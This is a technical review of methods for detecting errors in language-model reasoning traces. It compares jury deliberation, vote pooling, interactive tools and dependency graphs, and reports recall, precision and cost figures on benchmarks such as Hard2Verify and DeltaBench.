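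Three copies of gpt-oss-120b gave the following results, in percent. Specificity is calculated from the published rates.

| Text | Method | Recall | Precision | Specificity | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard2Verify | Best single reading | 55.3 | 85.0 | 92.9 | 69.3 |
| Hard2Verify | Majority vote | 52.4 | 87.2 | 94.4 | 67.4 |
| Hard2Verify | All flags united | 74.1 | 80.8 | 87.3 | 80.2 |
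| Hard2Verify | Deliberation | 78.6 | 80.8 | 86.4 | 82.3 |
| DeltaBench | Best single reading | 43.5 | 19.9 | 77.5 | 55.7 |
| DeltaBench | Majority vote | 40.5 | 21.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 |
| DeltaBench | All flags united | 61.5 | 17.2 | 61.9 | 61.7 |
| DeltaBench | Deliberation | 63.6 | 16.8 | 59.6 | 61.5 |

On Hard2Verify's written solutions, deliberation raised recall by 23 points and lowered precision by only 4. A single reading of these solutions misses almost half of the errors, but most of what it flags is a real error, so pooling readings can recover many missed errors while adding few false alarms.

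Separate readings miss partly different errors, even when the same model does all of them. If $r$ is the recall of one reading and the misses are independent, three readings together find a share of the errors equal to

$$1 - (1-r)^3$$

The three readings of Hard2Verify had an average recall of 0.54, so together they would have found about 90% of the errors if each reading missed errors independently. They found 74%, which means some errors are hard to find in any reading.

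Majority voting fails because it requires at least two of the three readings to flag the same step. If the readings are independent, the recall of the vote is

$$3r^2 - 2r^3$$

With $r = 0.54$ this is 0.56, hardly better than one reading. With $r = 0.4$ it is 0.35, which is worse. Two jurors may also notice the same mistake but cite different steps. Across the six juries that Wang and colleagues tested on Hard2Verify, majority voting had a precision of 86% to 93% but a recall of only 38% to 63%. Zhou and colleagues also found that voting removed false alarms but recovered few missed errors.

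### More flags or better flags?

On DeltaBench's raw traces, deliberation raised recall by 20 points but lowered specificity by 18. Balanced F1 rose by almost 6 points, while balanced accuracy rose only from 60.5 to 61.6. Balanced F1 rose more because it also increases when recall and specificity are closer together.

On DeltaBench, adding random flags to the best single reading would have produced more than two fifths of the improvement from deliberation. Flagging a fifth of the sections it had left unflagged would give a recall of about 55% and a specificity of 62%, for a balanced F1 of 58. On Hard2Verify, random flags could raise the best reading's score by less than half a point, so nearly all of the 13-point gain there reflects real detections.

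Some of the benefit may not show up on DeltaBench, because a correct flag can be scored as a false alarm under its labels. But the current evidence that pooling makes a critic better at telling errors from correct work comes mainly from written solutions.

### Is deliberation worth the cost?

Taking the union of the flags gives most of the benefit of deliberation without any discussion. On Hard2Verify, it gave 11 of the 13 points that deliberation gained for gpt-oss-120b, and on DeltaBench it scored slightly higher than deliberation. Deliberation beat the union for four of the six juries on Hard2Verify, by at most 3 points, and lost for the other two by 1 point or less.

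Discussion sometimes uncovers new errors. The gpt-oss-120b jury had higher recall after deliberating than its three initial lists combined, so the jurors must have found errors that none of them had listed at first. Deliberation and consolidation also produce one list without duplicates, which is easier to use than three overlapping ones. Wang and colleagues scored only the locations, so it is unclear whether the explanations in that list are more accurate than those in the initial lists.

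A jury can work well with copies of a single model. Three copies of gpt-oss-120b scored 82.3 on Hard2Verify, while a jury of five different small and medium-sized open models scored 80.8. The jurors' ability matters more than their variety, since three copies of the weaker Qwen3.6-27B scored only 72.5. Adding other models to a very strong juror helps little. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 alone and 84.4 in a jury with four other models.

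For the 200 solutions in Hard2Verify, the costs at July 2026 prices were as follows.

| Method | Model calls | Total cost | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading by Claude Opus 4.6 | 200 | $79.13 | 73.7 |
| Three gpt-oss-120b jurors, consolidation | 800 | $6.50 | 80.3 |
| Three gpt-oss-120b jurors, deliberation | 2,173 | $12.35 | 82.3 |

Deliberation used 7.6 times as many tokens as Opus 4.6 but cost less than a sixth as much, because gpt-oss-120b costs far less per token. Uniting the three lists scored 80.2, almost the same as consolidation, and would cost less than $6.50 because it needs only the first 600 calls.

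These costs are for solutions of about 2,000 tokens. A typical AIME 2026 trace is more than six times as long, and a juror rereads it on every turn of the deliberation. Deliberation is also slow because jurors speak one after another. Wang and colleagues consider it practical for filtering data and evaluating models, but possibly too slow for providing rewards during training.

### Can a model use the critique?

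Wang and colleagues also tested whether a jury's findings help a model correct itself, this time on raw traces. A jury of four open models flagged 877 of the 1,920 traces that Nemotron 3 Super wrote for AIME 2026, including 372 of the 384 with wrong answers and 505 with right answers. Nemotron then tried each problem again, once with only the locations of the flagged steps and once with the explanations and severity ratings as well.

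| | Right answers | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the retry | 57.6% | – | – |
| Retry with locations only | 71.2% | 146 of 372 | 27 of 505 |
| Retry with explanations and severity | 76.2% | 181 of 372 | 18 of 505 |

The explanations and ratings added 5 points when the locations were the same. Some explanations contained a corrected value, though, so the model may sometimes have copied that value instead of working out the correction itself. The improvement over the original answers is harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues didn't test a retry without feedback, and a second attempt alone would probably have fixed some wrong answers.

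### What the three approaches assume

| Approach | Main assumption | Tests on raw traces |
|---|---|---|
| OPV | The summary keeps the errors that matter | None |
| ARES | The model can judge a single claim correctly | Part of DeltaBench |
| Reasoning Jury | Separate readings miss different errors | Nearly all of DeltaBench |

Pooling has the safest assumption, because researchers can check it directly by comparing the readings. A failure of OPV's assumption is much harder to notice, since neither the checker nor the experts who label the summaries see the trace. ARES also needs someone to divide the trace into claims beforehand, and it can't find an error that covers only part of a claim.

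The published scores don't show which approach works best on raw traces, because ARES and Reasoning Jury used different models, measures and subsets of DeltaBench. The approaches could also be combined, for example by having several critics judge one claim at a time and keeping every flag that any of them raises.

### A tool for human readers

More false alarms may be acceptable if a person will review the flags. This is the reasoning behind ReasonDiag, an interactive tool that *When the Chain Breaks* introduced in March 2026. The tool splits a trace into sentences. A language model then picks out the ones that make a checkable claim and finds the earlier sentences each one depends on, and two checks follow.

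- **Facts.** A fact-checking program searches the web for evidence. If the sources conflict, or there are none, the tool flags the sentence.
- **Logic.** A language model translates the sentence and its premises into formulas, and a program called Z3 tests whether the conclusion follows. Even a small unstated assumption makes the test fail.

Both rules favour recall over precision. On the 13 relabelled DeltaBench traces, ReasonDiag had a recall of 80% and a precision of 31%, compared with 66% and 43% for GPT-5 with the better of its two prompts. ReasonDiag's F1 was lower, at 38.6 compared with 47.0. For every ten real errors, ReasonDiag finds about eight and raises roughly 26 flags for the reader to review, while GPT-5 finds six or seven and raises about 15.

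*When the Chain Breaks* defends accepting more false alarms in order to miss fewer errors, because a missed error can force the reader to search the whole trace, whereas a false alarm takes only one check. This argument depends on how quickly people can dismiss a false alarm, so the interface is designed to make that easy. It draws arcs from each flagged sentence to the later ones that depend on it, and clicking on a flag shows the premises or the evidence from the web.

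Sixteen people tried the tool on two traces. One of them, a mathematics undergraduate, started from the wrong answer at the end of a 97-step calculation and followed the red lines back to the error that caused it. The model had borrowed from the thousands digit in a subtraction but hadn't reduced that digit.

Participants gave ReasonDiag an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors, although one complained that its lines became impossible to follow when many crossed. All the participants used the tool, so the ratings don't show whether it helped them find more errors, or find them faster, than reading the plain text would have.

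## Do the errors in a trace affect the final answer?

Most errors in a raw trace are not part of the argument for the final answer. Yet traces in which critics find many errors are far more likely to end in a wrong answer. So an error can be a useful warning even if the answer doesn't depend on it.

### Tracing what an answer depends on

*ReasoningFlow* turns a trace into a graph. A language model splits the text into short statements, usually sentences, and labels each by its role, such as a plan, a deduction, an assumption or an answer. It then links each statement to related earlier ones. A link can mean, for example, that the earlier statement is a premise for the later one, or that the later statement contradicts or corrects the earlier one.

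Gemini 3 Flash then judges whether each deduction is correct, reading only the statements up to two links back. An error is unused if no chain of premises leads from it to an answer. If a chain exists, the method records whether the answer it leads to is right or wrong.

In the earlier trace about multiples of 4 and 6, the model first gets a total of 37, then corrects its mistake and reaches 33. The final answer doesn't depend on the mistake, but *ReasoningFlow*'s annotation guide also counts intermediate answers such as 37. Under that rule, the mistake led to a wrong answer, so it isn't classed as unused. The published counts may therefore understate how many errors don't affect the final answer.

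The table covers one trace per model for each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 and the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond.

| Model | Long reasoning | Unused errors, AIME | Unused errors, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Yes | 98 of 123 (80%) | 2,813 of 3,398 (83%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 192 of 215 (89%) | 2,529 of 2,928 (86%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | Yes | 39 of 61 (64%) | 1,060 of 1,409 (75%) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | No | 28 of 83 (34%) | 171 of 438 (39%) |
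| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 180 of 200 (90%) | 117 of 405 (29%) |

Averaged over the six results for reasoning-trained models, 79.6% of errors were unused, 6.0% led to a right answer anyway and 14.4% led to a wrong one.

A smaller share of reasoning-trained models' errors are harmful, but not necessarily a smaller number. On GPQA, 243 of DeepSeek-R1's errors led to a wrong answer, compared with 241 of DeepSeek-V3's on the same questions. DeepSeek-R1's share was lower because it also made about 2,400 more errors that didn't lead to a wrong answer.

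DeepSeek-V3's result on AIME doesn't fit the pattern and contradicts the paper's statement that models without long reasoning had low unused rates there. All 200 errors come from 30 solutions, so a few long, confused ones could explain the figure. Alternatively, the table may contain a mistake. The contrast between the two kinds of model is consistent only on GPQA.

### Checks on the counts

*ReasoningFlow* reviewed 153 of the errors the judge flagged and found that 61% were definitely errors, 19% were errors to some extent and 20% were not errors. It didn't measure how many errors the judge missed. The solving model failed to notice any error that survives into the final answer, and the judge may miss such errors for the same reason. If so, the counts understate the share of errors that affect the final answer.

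A gap in the graph can also make an error look unused. If the annotating model finds each link with probability $r$, a chain of $k$ links stays intact with probability

$$P(\text{chain intact}) = r^k$$

With $r = 0.9$ and 10 links, this is only 35%, although more than one chain may connect an error to the answer.

To test for such gaps, the team examined 30 unused errors from reasoning-trained models. In 12 cases the model had switched to another strategy, in 10 it had corrected the error, in 3 it had rejected the assumption behind it, and in 2 the error was an irrelevant fact. In the other 3, the graph lacked a link. Because the sample is small, the true rate of missing links could be as high as 27%. Even at that rate, nearly 60% of all errors would be unused.

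The team also had GPT-5.1 repeat the annotation of DeepSeek-R1's AIME traces. The share of errors that went unused barely changed, from 89.3% to 89.7%, but the share that led to a wrong answer fell from 7.0% to 1.1%. The figure for unused errors therefore depends less on the annotator than the split among the remaining errors does.

### How an unused error can still do harm

The graph shows which statements serve as premises in the text, but a model can draw on everything it has written so far. Abandoned text can therefore influence later reasoning without being a premise for it.

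*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) tested this by editing unfinished traces that ended with a branch the model had tried and abandoned. The model continued each trace eight times with the branch and eight times without it. Deleting the branch raised accuracy by roughly 8% to 14%, and replacing it with a short summary helped less. This shows that backtracking doesn't fully remove a branch's influence, but it doesn't directly measure the harm from abandoned errors, because an abandoned branch doesn't always contain an error.

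Sometimes a model makes a mistake by abandoning a branch of its reasoning. *ARBOR* (2026) studied traces on the 24 Game, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24. In 6.9% of the cases where a model abandoned a branch, that branch contained the trace's own solution. A critic that looks only for false statements might miss this mistake.

### Flagged errors and wrong answers

Wang and colleagues ran a jury over 1,920 AIME 2026 traces, and the results show how much we can infer about the final answer from flagged errors. In the table, a trace is flagged if the jury found at least one defect that it rated minor or worse.

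| | Wrong answer | Right answer | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 372 | 505 | 42% |
| Not flagged | 12 | 1,031 | 1% |

Overall, 20% of the answers were wrong. A flagged trace is about twice as likely as average to end in a wrong answer, but its answer is still more likely to be right than wrong. The absence of flags is strong evidence that the answer is right.

Traces with wrong answers had about five times as many defects on average, but because right answers were four times as common, about 45% of all defects were in traces that ended correctly. The gap was larger for "fatal" defects, which averaged 2.31 in traces with wrong answers and 0.17 in traces with right ones. Jurors were told to use "fatal" only for false rules or facts that could carry over to other problems, so the label doesn't just record that the answer was wrong.

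Even in a trace with a wrong answer, the flagged defects may not be the cause. In one such trace, the jury found three defects. The first was an overstatement that the model corrected in the next step, and the second was a gap in a proof whose conclusion was true. The third, rated fatal, was that the trace broke off before the model used a correct formula it had already derived. Truncated or incomplete solutions account for 254 of the 3,384 defects. A trace that never reaches an answer is automatically wrong, so part of the link between defects and wrong answers exists by definition.

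Critics may also notice a wrong answer first and then look for a fault to explain it. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* tested this on 237 numbered solutions to hard physics questions. These solutions are tidier than raw traces. The prompt gave critics an answer and described it as correct. Critics flagged flawed solutions 66 percentage points less often when that answer was the solution's own wrong answer rather than the true one. When the prompt gave a wrong answer for a flawless solution, critics flagged the solution 58 points more often, and 83% of the new flags pointed to a step inside the reasoning.

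Wang and colleagues' jurors had no answer key, but a model that can solve AIME problems may produce its own answer. The defect counts could therefore partly reflect disagreement between that answer and the trace's final answer.

### What a retry gains

Flags can be useful even when most of the flagged traces are right. In Wang and colleagues' retry experiment, the model corrected more wrong answers and lost fewer right ones when it received explanations and severity ratings along with the locations of the defects than when it received the locations alone. The fuller feedback did better on 15 of the 29 problems with flagged traces, worse on one and equally well on the rest, so the advantage didn't come from just a few problems.

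The table shows accuracy over all 1,920 traces if the model retries only some of them and keeps its other answers.

| Traces retried | Number | With locations only | With explanations and severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Those with a fatal defect | 338 | 83.5% | 85.3% |
| All flagged traces | 877 | 86.2% | 88.5% |

With full feedback, retrying the traces with fatal defects gained about 30 right answers per 100 retries. Retrying the other flagged traces gained about 11 per 100, partly because more of them already had right answers. Part of each gain may come from the second attempt itself rather than the feedback.

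### Late backtracking as a warning sign

The pattern of backtracking in a trace also gives some information about its answer, even if no critic has located an error. *The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) studied 6,000 traces that Qwen3-8B wrote for 60 AIME problems. The same model, with its reasoning mode off, scored how clearly each line backtracked.

Backtracking alone was a poor sign of a wrong answer, because at a moderate cutoff it occurred in at least 93% of the traces with right answers and almost all of those with wrong ones. On AIME 2024, it typically began after about 2,000 words in traces with right answers and 3,000 in traces with wrong ones. The groups differed more clearly in the last twentieth of a trace, where 4% to 5% of the lines backtracked if the answer was right and 21% to 25% if it was wrong. Traces with wrong answers also had between two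 and three times as many clusters of backtracks, meaning two or more with gaps of at most 500 words. Other models and datasets showed the same pattern, though it was weaker on GPQA.

Problem difficulty could explain part of this, since hard problems lead to both more backtracking and more wrong answers. The pattern was also a worse filter than trace length on AIME 2024. Discarding traces with suspicious clusters raised accuracy from 73.2% to 77.8% but removed 47% of the traces. Discarding every trace over 12,000 words raised accuracy to 80.6% and removed 30%. A filter that used only the first 2,000 words of each trace removed 22% of the traces and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 73.5%.

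Reflections late in a trace rarely correct a wrong answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) located every candidate answer in traces from eight reasoning-trained models on five sets of mathematics problems. More than 90% of the reflections after a first answer confirmed it, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

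This can be consistent with the finding that models correct or abandon most of their errors, because Kang and colleagues counted only changes after the first answer, and much of the repair happens earlier. *ReasoningFlow* found that models checked an individual statement mid-reasoning 19 times per trace, on average, and a whole answer 6 times. When a model explicitly corrected a statement, the judge rated 64% of the originals and 84% of the replacements as correct. These corrections therefore improved accuracy overall, although most of the statements they replaced were already rated correct.

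### Right answers with flawed reasoning

Some errors enter the argument without making the final answer wrong. Wu and colleagues' audit suggests that this happens in about 7.0% of a dataset filtered only by final answer. They counted a solution as flawed only if their checker found an error in at least six of eight readings, so they may have missed subtler flaws. Of the 50 flagged solutions that experts examined, 24 contained faulty logic and 19 had changed the problem or added a false condition. The audit used written summaries, so these flaws were mostly in the argument itself.

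*The Answer Is Not the Argument* reports errors in 24 of the 154 solutions with correct answers, or 16%. The share with a flawed final argument may be lower, because the labels mark the first false step even if the answer doesn't depend on it or the model made it while exploring an approach it later dropped. The labels are also uncertain, since the lead author had to settle 16 of the 24.

Pham and colleagues found a much larger overlap between flawed traces and right answers in tasks based on a supplied text. Of the traces with at least one step unfaithful to the text, 49.5% still reached the right answer. In some of these, the model relied on a remembered fact that happened to fit, and in others it partly corrected itself.

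An answer key doesn't help critics find errors in solutions that reach the right answer. In the physics experiment, giving critics the right answer raised recall by 30 points on solutions with wrong answers. On flawed solutions with right answers, recall fell by 8 points, a change small enough to be due to chance.

### Which errors does a critic need to find?

Recall counts all errors equally, so it can be a poor measure of a critic's usefulness. *ReasoningFlow* reports that 23 of DeepSeek-R1's 215 errors on AIME led to an answer. A critic that found only the other 192 would have 89% recall but miss every error that led to an answer. It would be worse at judging whether the answers had sound support than a critic that found only those 23, which would have 11% recall.

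A critic that is deciding whether to trust an answer, or choosing among several, needs to find only the errors that the answer depends on. Checking only the written solution can be enough. Wu and colleagues had a small reasoning-trained model answer each AIME 2025 problem eight times and weighted its answers by how often their checker approved the written solutions. This raised accuracy to 68.0%, from 63.8% with a simple majority vote.

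A critic that filters training data should also find flaws in the final argument and false claims that the model never corrected, since a new model may learn to imitate both. Mistakes that the model corrected are less of a concern. When Kang and colleagues trained two models on the same amount of text, traces with more reflections raised accuracy by about 4 points, almost entirely because first answers improved. A wrong final answer isn't always a reason to discard a trace. *Shape of Thought* (2025) argues that such traces can still teach a model something, because many of their steps are correct.

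Training a PRM to score every step requires finding every error and every successful correction. A critic that guides a model while it is still reasoning also needs to look for every error, because nobody can know yet which ones will affect the answer. Catching an error early could keep a failed branch from influencing what follows.
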